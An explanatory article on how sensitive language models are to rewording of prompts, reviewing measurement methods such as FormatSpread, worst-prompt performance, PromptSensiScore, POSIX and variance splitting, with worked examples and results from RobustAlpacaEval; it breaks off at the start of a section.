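# Resilience of language models to differently worded prompts: what it means, how it is measured and how models are trained for it

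## What the goal is and where it came from

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces an answer. People word the same request in many ways, and the quality of the answer often changes with the wording. A resilient model performs well across those wordings and across the people who write them.

Users can ask whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam in many ways. One might paste in the subject line and type "Is this spam?" A more formal user might ask the model to determine, on the basis of the subject, whether to treat the email as spam. A third might write, "Examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam." A resilient model tells all three that the email is probably spam and gives each of them a sound reason. The explanations can differ in length or phrasing, but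 the verdict shouldn't depend on how the user worded the question.

Rewording a prompt changed the answer of at least one real model. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave close versions of the two formal wordings to Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model. Given one version, the model replied that the email was likely spam because the subject line looked like a sensational or misleading claim. Given the other, it replied that there was no sign of spam, partly because the email had no spelling mistakes and addressed a specific person. An automatic grader scored the first reply at 0.9922 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second at 0.0005.

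The goal is for a model to give good answers and to keep giving them when the wording of the prompt changes. Consistency alone is easy to achieve but not enough, because a model that answers "not spam" to everything is perfectly consistent but useless as a spam filter.

### Prompts, templates and instruction tuning

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a document. At that stage, it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning.

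Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, describes how this usually works. Developers start with existing datasets, such as a few thousand film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". They use a template, a fixed wording with a gap, to turn each item into an instruction and an expected response. The template might be "Is the following review positive or negative?" followed by a gap for the review. Training then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the expected response when given the instruction. The model sees only one phrasing of each task unless a dataset has several templates, in which case the same review appears in several phrasings.

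Templates serve the same purpose in testing. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and the tester usually writes one template per task and inserts each question into it. One example is "Write a word that omits the letter", followed by a gap for the letter. A company also uses a template when it writes one instruction for a program that sorts its customers' emails and leaves a gap for each new email.

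All of this assumes that a request consists of a task-level instruction, which describes the task in general, and the material to apply it to. Cao and colleagues illustrate the split with customer service. The task-level instruction tells the model to act as a representative and help a customer who has trouble reaching a website. A separate line supplies the case, a customer who has been unable to sign in for four days. Actual users rarely write like that. They write a case-level query, one complete request that already includes the details, such as "help this customer, who hasn't been able to sign in since Monday". Testers who vary task-level instructions reword only the general description, while those who vary case-level queries reword the whole request.

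### How the question arose

The following account is historical. The early studies tested models from 2024 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how the systems people use now perform.

Around 2023 the big benchmarks, such as BIG-bench, HELM and MMLU, used a single prompt template per task for every model. This is a problem if the template affects scores, and there were informal reports that it did. In June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted that an internal model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose by 6 to 10 points when he and a colleague labelled the answer options "(A)" instead of "A".

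Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, turned this sort of anecdote into a measurement. Their tool, FormatSpread, changes a prompt's layout but not its words. It starts from an existing layout, say a line beginning "Passage:" and another beginning "Answer:", and breaks it into the label, the mark after the label, the spacing between the lines, upper or lower case, and the numbering style of any list. A hand-written grammar gives the values each part can take, and extra rules exclude combinations that nobody would naturally write. Any layout with the same labels and structure counts as equivalent to the original.

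FormatSpread then samples some of these layouts and looks for the most and least accurate. The difference between their accuracies is the spread. Running every layout on every question would take too much compute, so the tool uses half of its compute to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst. After each small batch of questions, it shifts its tests towards the layouts most likely to be the best or worst.

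On 53 tasks, with ten random layouts per task, the spread in accuracy reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Later papers tend to repeat this maximum, but the median spread was 7.5 points. A wider search over 320 layouts found a gap of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B, while GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Trying more layouts can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the medians are a better guide to an ordinary task. Even the medians come from classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt, a fairly specialised way to use a language model.

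In one task, the model sorts short passages by the type of stereotype they contain. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When Sclar and colleagues scored the answers by a different method, the same deletion cut accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The effect therefore depends partly on the scoring method, so the 78-point jump is not a property of the model alone.

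When one prompt layout beat another on one model, the same layout also won on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A benchmark that uses a single layout for every model therefore favours some models by accident.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a task's instruction changed the ranking of models. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 200 rewordings of the instruction for each task, and a human annotator removed the bad ones. The study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million combinations of model, question and wording. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one valid instruction and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written rewordings, at least one pair of valid instructions produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed.

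Changing just "omits" to "lacks" in "Write a word that omits the letter" lowered UltraLM-13B's accuracy from 62% to 19% and raised Flan-T5-XL's from 54% to 81%. Mizrahi and colleagues picked examples like this because the differences were large, so they are not typical. But since the change helped one model and hurt the other, the reason can't just be that "lacks" is clearer. The models might also have seen some of the instructions during training and done better on those, so the team repeated the analysis with instructions that people had written after the models were trained. They found similar inconsistencies.

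Both studies varied the template. Cao and colleagues thought this missed the situation of most users, for three reasons. An average over a whole task hides the possibility that the best instruction differs from one question to the next. Varying only the instruction leaves out the user's own material, which people also word differently. And picking the best template requires a test set with known answers, which a person with one question doesn't have. So they rewrote each whole query ten ways and looked at its lowest score. For every model they tried, the lowest scores were far below the highest. This led them to call for "more resilient LLMs that can maintain high performance across diverse prompts".

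Their first complaint has held up well. Sadrieh tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example. A wording that helps with one question can hurt with another, and often no single wording is best overall. Sadrieh calls the goal a "prompt-agnostic" model.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, compared with 1.64 points for changes to sentence structure.

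### Two readings of "diverse prompts"

The phrase "diverse prompts" can mean the same request in different words, as when three people ask about the same suspicious email, or different requests from different users at different times. Research has mostly tested the first, narrower meaning. The broader one covers a student, a nurse and a retired engineer who ask about different things and write differently. It also covers next year's users, who will bring up topics and expressions that this year's test set doesn't contain.

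A model can do well on one reading and badly on the other. It might give the same correct verdict on the spam email under every wording and still handle a nurse's clipped shorthand poorly. It might also score well over a large and varied collection of prompts even though its answers depend on the wording, which is harder to see because the average doesn't show it. A score of 80% could mean that the model is right on every wording of 80% of the requests and wrong on every wording of the rest, or that it is right on 80% of the wordings of each request. In the second case, any user could get a wrong answer because of their wording, but they could usually fix it by rephrasing if they knew it was wrong.

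How much the narrow reading matters to a developer depends on who writes the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that someone building a single-purpose application, such as a tool that judges the sentiment of news articles, controls the template and can search for the wording that works best. For that developer, sensitivity to wording mainly means extra work at the start, but the work has to be repeated with every change of model, since good layouts carried over poorly from one model to another in the FormatSpread tests. The maker of a general chatbot can't control what users type, and so needs a model that performs well without anyone tuning the prompt. The company that trains the underlying model also lacks this control, because it cannot know what templates its customers will write.

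The broad reading matters to all of these developers because they test their models before release. The test prompts often come from the developer's own staff or an older public dataset, so the score measures how well the model works for people who write similar prompts. If users write differently, or start to after a year, the score may no longer apply, even if the model handles rewordings of the old test prompts flawlessly.

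### Wording that ought to matter

A model should ignore differences in wording that carry no meaning, but its answers should still change when the wording shows that users want different things. "Is this spam?" and "Is this spam? Answer in one word" should get different replies, and somebody who writes like a ten-year-old probably wants a simpler explanation than somebody who writes like a dermatologist.

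It can be hard to tell whether a rewording preserves a question's meaning, and researchers can get it wrong too. Kostić and colleagues show a multiple-choice question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities" in a version they class as meaning-preserving. The individual words are synonyms, but only the first phrase is the name of Maslow's theory. The original question tests whether the model knows that term, while the new one tests whether it can work out which invented phrase fits the description. That is arguably harder, and a psychology student might hesitate over it too. Kostić and colleagues had told the language model that did the rewriting to leave specialist terms alone, but it changed this one. They don't report how many questions have this problem, so an unknown part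 of the 7.72-point drop may come from questions whose meaning changed.

Sclar and colleagues deliberately avoided synonyms and changed only layout and capitals, so their variants are very safe to treat as equivalent but cover a narrow range. Rewording is closer to what people do but introduces more mistakes. Mizrahi and colleagues' annotator rejected about 10% of the machine-written instructions for one benchmark and about 16% for another. A second person who judged a sample of 375 agreed with the annotator in over 90% of cases but not all, so even people don't always agree on what counts as the same instruction.

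The goal also differs from resistance to deliberate attacks, in which someone writes a prompt to make a model misbehave. Resilience concerns ordinary people who want a good answer.

Faulty rewordings do not account for the early findings. When Mizrahi and colleagues put the rejected instructions back in and ranked the models again by their performance over the whole set, the order barely changed. They attributed the one exception mostly to an error in the benchmark's scoring script.

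## How resilience to wording is measured

Researchers measure resilience by asking a model the same questions in several wordings and grading every answer. The scores form a grid with one row for each of the $m$ questions and one column for each of the $n$ wordings. In the formulas below, $s_{ij}$ is the score on question $i$ in wording $j$. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The measures differ in how they reduce this grid to a single number, so the same model can look resilient on one measure and not on another.

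Take two imaginary models that each answer four questions in three wordings:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |

Model A gets questions 1 and 2 right in every wording and questions 3 and 4 wrong in every wording. Model B gets every question right in at least one wording and wrong in at least one other. Both models score 50% on each of the three wordings, so several common measures give the same result for both.

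### Scores for whole templates

The most basic measure is the average over all questions and wordings:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_{ij}$$

Average accuracy across wordings estimates how often a user with a randomly chosen wording gets a right answer. Mizrahi and colleagues recommended such averages instead of a score from a single template. The average is necessary for any claim of resilience, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy varies between wordings, and it is 50% for both models.

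To compare templates, testers first average each column of the grid, which gives a score for each template:

$$S_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}s_{ij}$$

The best-to-worst spread is then $\max_j S_j-\min_j S_j$, which depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring templates. Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread tool searches for this spread.

The standard deviation uses all the templates. It is the typical distance of a template's score from the average:

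$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(S_j-\bar{s})^2}$$

A single outlying template affects the standard deviation less than it affects the gap between the best and worst scores, but the standard deviation treats unusually high and unusually low scores alike. A model that scores 80% on nine templates and 40% on one has a standard deviation of 12 points, and so does a model that scores 40% on nine and 80% on one, though a developer would much rather ship the first.

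Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose estimating the whole distribution of template scores instead. A developer can then read off any quantile, the score that a given share of templates fall at or below. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user of a consumer product who doesn't know how to write prompts would get. A low quantile is also more stable than the minimum, because the worst template's score can keep dropping as the tester adds templates, while the 5% quantile settles near a fixed value once the sample is large.

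The full distribution is expensive, because 100 templates take 100 times as many model calls as one. The team's method, PromptEval, estimates it from a small part of the grid. It borrows a statistical model from educational testing, where pupils may sit different sets of questions and the examiner has to allow for some sets being harder. Here the templates take the place of the pupils:

$$P(s_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

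The parameter $\theta_j$ describes how well template $j$ works, and $\beta_i$ describes how hard question $i$ is. If a template is sampled mostly with hard questions, the statistical model corrects for that.

PromptEval first chooses which cells of the grid to fill. At each step it pairs one of the templates with the fewest results so far with one of the least-used questions, so that no template ends up with too little data. It then fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. There may be too little data to estimate a separate number for every template and question, so the method can also calculate $\theta$ and $\beta$ from features of the texts. Finally, it fills every empty cell with the predicted chance of a right answer and averages each column, using actual results where it has them. Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles for 100 templates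 on MMLU using only as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs, or 2% of the full grid.

The method only covers the templates that the tester supplies. It also assumes that a better template is better on every question, since $\theta_j$ has the same value throughout its column. When fitted to the full grid for Model B, the formula predicts a two-thirds chance of success on questions 1 and 2 and a one-third chance on questions 3 and 4, whatever the wording. It gives each template the correct score of 50%, but it doesn't capture which wording fails on which question. This doesn't matter for scoring templates, but it makes the 5% quantile a poor guide to what an unlucky user gets, because someone with one question doesn't use one template for a whole dataset.

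### The worst template and the worst wording for each question

Two different quantities go by the name of worst-case performance. One is the score of the worst template over the whole dataset. The other is the worst-prompt performance that Cao and colleagues proposed, which takes the lowest score on each question and then averages over questions:

$$\text{worst template}=\min_j\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_{ij}\qquad\qquad\text{worst-prompt performance}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\min_j s_{ij}$$

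The formulas differ only in whether the minimum is taken before or after the average. Model A scores 50% on both. Model B scores 50% on its worst template, but its worst-prompt performance is 0% because it fails every question under at least one wording.

Worst-prompt performance can never be higher than the worst template's score. Whichever template is worst overall, each question's lowest score is at or below its score under that template. By the same reasoning, the best-to-worst gap for whole templates can never exceed the average gap for individual questions. Sadrieh calls these gaps the global span and the local span and uses them to define an interaction fraction:

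$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

If one template is best on every question and another is worst on every question, the two spans are equal and the fraction is 0. A developer could then solve much of the problem by switching templates. For Model B, the global span is 0 and the local span is 1, so the fraction is 1 and no choice of template helps. The fraction is undefined for Model A because it shows no variation.

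Many papers confuse the two quantities. Cao and colleagues took the worst wording of each query separately, because no template is shared by their whole set. Sadrieh's thesis, which is otherwise careful to separate the quantities, cites their work as an example of measuring the best and worst template for a dataset. The difference matters when comparing results, because the gap for individual queries would usually be larger than the gap between whole templates, even on the same model and data. Sclar and colleagues report spreads between whole templates, while Cao and colleagues' gap of 45 points for Llama-2-70b-chat is based on individual queries.

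A developer who controls the template needs the first quantity. The second is more relevant to a general chatbot, but it is pessimistic because few users will pick the worst of eleven wordings every time.

### Why the minimum falls as wordings are added

Worst-prompt performance is based on the lowest score each question gets across the wordings tested. Adding more wordings can therefore lower it, even though the model hasn't changed, but can never raise it.

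Cao and colleagues measured how the worst score for Llama-2-70b-chat changes with the number of wordings, averaging over all possible subsets of each size. It was 29.18 with one wording, 13.95 with five and 9.38 with eleven. They concluded that ten rewordings plus the original were enough because the curve levels off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the score by 0.55 points, or about a twentieth. A worst score over eleven wordings therefore isn't comparable with one over fifty.

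Testers can get round this by fixing the number of wordings in the comparison. Suppose a model gets a question right in $c$ of $n$ wordings. If someone draws $k$ different wordings at random, the chance that the model gets all of them right is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Averaging this over all questions gives the expected worst score among $k$ wordings. For Model B it is 50% for one wording, 17% for two and 0% for three, while Model A stays at 50% throughout. Two teams that use different numbers of wordings could both report the score for the same $k$, such as five.

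A minimum is also sensitive to single mistakes, because one grading error or one rewording that accidentally changes the question is enough to turn a question's score from 1 to 0.

### How much the answers to one question vary

An alternative to the minimum is to measure how far a question's scores differ from each other. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, do this with PromptSensiScore, or PSS. For each question, they take every pair of wordings, find the difference between the two scores, and average the differences. They then average over questions:

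$$\text{PSS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{j<k}|s_{ij}-s_{ik}|$$

With right-or-wrong scoring, PSS is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different scores. It is 0 for Model A. Each of Model B's questions has three pairs of wordings, and the scores differ in two of them, so its PSS is 2/3. The formula also works when a grader gives marks between 0 and 1, and PSS is then the expected difference between the two wordings' marks.

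Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, though they add that a coding assistant may need a lower score. They give no derivation for the threshold. It is more lenient than it may sound, because with their twelve prompts per question, a model could get 18% of the questions right with half the prompts and wrong with the other half, be consistently right or wrong on the rest, and still score just under 0.1.

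The standard deviation can also be computed across the wordings of each query and then averaged over queries, as Cao and colleagues do. For Model B, this gives 0.47, although the standard deviation of its template scores is 0. A paper that reports "the standard deviation across prompts" therefore has to specify whether it was computed within each query or across template scores.

Both PSS and the question-level standard deviation are zero for a question that the model always gets wrong, so a weak model can look stable. In Cao and colleagues' test, the model with the lowest average score also had the lowest standard deviation. To correct for this, Sadrieh counts only solvable questions, those that the model gets right in at least one wording. If Model B were given ten more questions that it always got wrong, in addition to its original four, its average within-question variance would fall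 from 0.22 to 0.06, but the figure for solvable questions would stay at 0.22. On multiple-choice tests, however, a lucky guess will make almost any question count as solvable if there are enough wordings.

### Measures that do not use the right answer

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, designed two measures for developers who use a language model to sort text into classes. Their sensitivity measure needs no answer key. The developer rewords the instruction many times, 30 in their experiments, and averages the model's predicted probability for each class over the rewordings. Call this average $\bar{p}(c\mid x)$ for class $c$ and input $x$. Sensitivity is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a standard measure of how spread out it is, divided by the largest value it could have with $C$ classes:

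$$\text{sensitivity}(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c}\bar{p}(c\mid x)\ln\bar{p}(c\mid x)$$

If a spam filter labels an email as spam under all ten rewordings of its instruction, the sensitivity is 0. If nine rewordings lead to "spam" and one to "not spam", the sensitivity is 0.47, and an even split gives 1.

The consistency measure does need an answer key, because it compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

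$$\text{consistency}(x,x')=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_c|\bar{p}(c\mid x)-\bar{p}(c\mid x')|$$

If a model labels one spam email "spam" under 90% of rewordings and another under 40%, the consistency between the two emails is 0.5. Errica and colleagues use sensitivity and consistency together to decide what to fix. If sensitivity is above zero and consistency is high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the class, and a better prompt may solve the problem. If consistency is low, the same rewordings cause different mistakes on similar inputs, and the model may be at fault.

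A spam filter that answers "not spam" to every message gets a perfect score on both measures. Errica and colleagues intend them as a supplement to accuracy. In their results, Llama-3-70B was less sensitive to wording on the task where it was less accurate. It had a sensitivity of 0.043 and an accuracy score of 0.627 when it sorted scientific papers into seven fields, compared with 0.127 and 0.848 when it sorted questions by type.

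The sensitivity formula can also give a high score to a model that is uncertain but unaffected by wording. If a model gives "spam" a probability of 50% under every rewording, the average is 50% and sensitivity is 1. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, so the model nearly always chooses its most probable output.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, start from a gap in all measures that rely on correctness. One model might give the same wrong answer in every wording, and another might give a different wrong answer each time. Both score 0 throughout, but the second is clearly more sensitive. Their index compares probabilities instead of scores. Let $x_j$ be wording $j$ of a question, $y_j$ the model's response to it, and $L_j$ the length of that response in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For one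 question, the index is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_k)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over questions. The calculation takes the response to one wording and works out how probable the same response would have been under another. If the wording makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. Dividing by $L_j$ stops long responses from counting more than short ones.

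POSIX scores are easier to interpret when converted to factors. Llama-2-7b had a POSIX of 0.16 for paraphrased MMLU questions, meaning a change of wording typically shifted the probability of a response by a factor of about 1.2 per token. For changes of template, its POSIX was 1.12, a factor of about 3 per token. POSIX can be above zero even when the model gives the same response every time, because its confidence in that response may still change.

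Like Errica and colleagues' sensitivity, POSIX does not measure whether the answers are right. It also requires the model's internal probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings. The 21 wordings that Chatterjee and colleagues used take 420 comparisons for each question. They acknowledge that two responses to an open-ended request can mean the same thing in different words, yet one may have a very low probability under the prompt that produced the other. Two equally good explanations of why an email is spam could therefore raise the index.

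### Splitting the variance

A model's results vary for two obvious reasons: some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of a question work better than others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two. Write $\bar{s}_i$ for the average score on question $i$ over its wordings. The distance of any single score from the overall average splits into two parts:

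$$s_{ij}-\bar{s}=(\bar{s}_i-\bar{s})+(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)$$

To get the variance, square both sides and average over the whole grid. The right-hand side then also contains the product of the two brackets. That product averages to zero, because the distances of a question's scores from their own mean always add up to zero. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{total variance}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i(\bar{s}_i-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{variance of question means}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)^2}_{\text{mean variance within questions}}$$

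The brittleness score is the mean variance within questions divided by the total variance. Romanou and colleagues sum both quantities across several benchmarks before dividing, so benchmarks with more total variance carry more weight.

Model A's question means are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each is 1/2 away from the overall average of 1/2, so the variance of the means is 1/4. The model's scores don't vary within any question, so its brittleness score is 0.

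Model B's question means are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Each is 1/6 from the average of 1/2, so the variance of the means is 1/36. Within a question, the variance of right-or-wrong scores is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 for every question. The total variance is 1/36 + 8/36 = 1/4, the same as for Model A. The brittleness score is 2/9 divided by 1/4, which is 8/9.

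Because the brittleness score is the ratio of variance within questions to total variance, it can rise when a model gets better. For example, on a test of 100 questions in two wordings, an older model might get 60 right in both, 30 wrong in both and 10 right in only one. A newer model also gets those 30 right in both wordings, but still gets the same 10 right in only one. The variance within questions is 0.025 for both models, but the total variance falls from 0.228 to 0.048 because the newer model gets nearly everything right. The brittleness score therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.53, even though no user is worse off and worst-prompt performance has risen from 60% to 90%.

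Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this effect and suggest that it explains the high brittleness on two of their benchmarks. The ratio shows how much a benchmark's results depend on difficulty and how much on wording, but the variance within questions is a better measure of whether a model has become more resilient. When answers are scored as right or wrong, PSS equals this variance times $2n/(n-1)$, so the two differ only in scale. In the example of 100 questions, PSS is 0.1 for both models.

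The variance within questions also combines two effects that need different remedies. Some templates lower the chance of a correct answer on every question, while some wordings lower it on one question and raise it on another. Sadrieh's interaction fraction, or simply the list of template scores, helps to tell these effects apart.

### Separating noise from wording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the tester runs each wording only once, the variance within questions includes this randomness. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so they describe their estimate as an upper bound on the variance due to wording.

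The bound can be very loose. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, however the user words it. A tester who tries eleven wordings of each of many questions, running each wording once, will measure a brittleness score of about 0.91 and a worst-prompt performance of $0.9^{11}$, or about 31%. Both figures make the model look badly unreliable, but all of the apparent sensitivity to wording is noise.

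Rerunning identical prompts solves the problem. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance of a right answer to question $i$ in wording $j$, and $\bar{p}_i$ its average over wordings. Romanou and colleagues derive a version of their formula with three parts, which for right-or-wrong scores becomes

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\text{Var}_i(\bar{p}_i)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\text{mean}_i\,\text{Var}_j(p_{ij})}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{\text{mean}_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}_{\text{noise}}$$

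A single run can't separate wording from noise, but two runs of each prompt can. Take one question in two wordings, with chances of success $p_1$ and $p_2$. Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2p_2(1-p_2)$. A run of one and a run of the other disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtract the average disagreement between reruns from the disagreement between wordings, and what remains is

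$$(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The effect of wording can be measured as how much more often different wordings disagree than reruns of the same wording do. This excess is zero if the wording makes no difference, even if the model's answers vary from run to run. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another, reruns disagree 34% of the time on average and different wordings disagree 50% of the time. The excess is 16 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.4 difference between the two chances. A tester can't measure the excess accurately for one question from a few runs, but the average over hundreds of questions is reliable.

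Random variation between runs can lower the worst score even when the wording stays the same. To account for this, the tester runs one wording eleven times, takes the lowest score for each question, and compares the result with the lowest score for each question over eleven different wordings. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that wording matters.

Several of these studies set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the noise. Romanou and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.5, but they note that the output of models accessed through a company's servers may still vary from run to run. Results at temperature zero also apply to the product only if it runs at that setting.

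### What a developer would need to report

No single measure can support a claim of resilience. A developer who makes the claim would need to publish:

- The number of questions and wordings, how the wordings were written and checked, the model's settings and the number of runs.
- The average score over all questions and wordings.
- The score of each template, or at least the lowest and a low quantile, if customers will use fixed templates.
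- A count of how many questions the model got right in none of the wordings, in one, in two, and so on up to all of them. With one run of each wording, a reader can work out worst-prompt performance, the expected worst of $k$ wordings, PSS and the brittleness score from this count. Model A has two questions at zero and two at three, while Model B has two at one and two at two. If the grader gives marks between 0 and 1, the developer can publish each question's scores instead.
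- The same count for one wording run as many times as there are wordings. The claim is credible if the average is high and the two counts look alike.
- A margin of error for each figure. Ten wordings of one question aren't ten independent tests, so the calculation should resample whole questions and not single answers.
- The same figures for an earlier or competing model on the same questions and wordings, since there is no agreed threshold for any of these measures.

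## The worst-wording test on open-ended requests

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval to measure how badly a model can do on an ordinary request when the user words it unluckily. Its requests are open-ended, like the question about the dermatologist email, and many have no single right answer, so the benchmark can't use an answer key.

The requests come from TinyAlpacaEval, a set of 100 that stands in for the larger AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the team then reviewed and revised them by hand to keep the meaning and make them sound natural. Each request has eleven wordings, including the original.

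In one of the worked examples in GPT-4's instructions, "I want you to act as a Tiktok Ads Keywords generator" becomes "Your role will be to serve as a TikTok Ads Keywords generator", and the limit of five keywords stays in place. The finished paraphrases differ a lot in wording. On average, turning one into another takes word changes equal to 72% of its length.

Checking many thousands of prompts by hand is impractical. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to paraphrase factual questions and checks the paraphrases automatically. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the paraphrase has passed a test of equivalence to the original question.

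RobustAlpacaEval scores models by win rate. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a reference answer, and the judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo, so it compares other models' answers with its own.

### Results for seven models

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and six small or mid-sized open models. The worst score, best score and standard deviation below are calculated within each request and then averaged across requests. The last column is the standard deviation divided by the average.

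| Model | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 11.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 19.07 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 13.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 16.25 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 15.61 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 14.60 | 0.67 |
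| ChatGPT | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 12.86 | 0.64 |

Every model's worst score is below or very close to a third of its average. Llama-2-70b-chat does slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on its best wordings but loses to it nine times out of ten on its worst. The best score overstates how well Llama compares, though, because it is based on comparing the best of Llama's eleven attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answer, rather than with GPT-4 Turbo's best of eleven.

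The seven models rank differently on the original requests than on the average over all eleven wordings. Llama-2-7b-chat drops from fourth, with a score of 25.61, to sixth, and Gemma-1.1-7b and Llama-2-70b-chat swap first and second place. A leaderboard that uses one wording per request can therefore mislead on open-ended requests too, as Mizrahi and colleagues found for task instructions.

### Do larger models cope better?

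Cao and colleagues concluded that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust. They cite the standard deviation, which rose from 13.32 to 15.61 between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models and from 11.78 to 19.07 between the two Gemma models.

Raw standard deviations aren't comparable across these models, because their averages are so different and a weak model can look stable just by losing nearly every comparison. Dividing each standard deviation by the model's average reverses the trend. As model size increases, the ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.53 for Llama-2 and from 0.77 to 0.61 for Gemma, although the 13B Llama is no steadier than the 7B.

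That correction may go too far, since it rewards any rise in the average. Another option is to divide by the largest standard deviation that a given average allows, which is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}$ for scores between 0 and 1. The resulting ratios are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.34 for the three Llama-2 models, and 0.33 and 0.41 for the two Gemma models. The choice of denominator therefore affects whether larger models look steadier, less steady or about the same.

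Worst scores can be compared directly across models. For Llama-2, the worst score was 5.42 for the smallest model, 4.83 for the middle one and 9.38 for the largest. For Gemma, it rose from 4.42 for the smaller model to 8.73 for the larger. Users who happened to choose the worst wording therefore did better with the largest model in each family, even though the gap between the best and worst wordings was wider. Five models from two families are too few to establish a rule about size, but these results don't support the claim that size fails to help.

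### How much of the gap is chance?

Some of the gap between the best and worst scores, such as Llama-2-70b-chat's 45 points, may come from random variation between runs, but Cao and colleagues don't describe rerunning identical prompts to measure it. They also don't give the sampling settings, so a reader can't tell whether the models answered at temperature zero. They left out error bars, explaining that the work was a new benchmark and a preliminary assessment.

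Their figures for smaller sets of wordings suggest that a typical user would notice a smaller difference. With two wordings per request, Llama-2-70b-chat has an average worst score of 21.01 and an average best of 37.34. The difference of 16.33 points is how far the score moves, on average, when a user swaps one wording for another at random. It is also the model's PromptSensiScore, a measure from Zhuo and colleagues, on a scale of 0 to 100. They call a model highly robust if it scores below 10. The difference includes the same unknown amount of noise.

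### A later run

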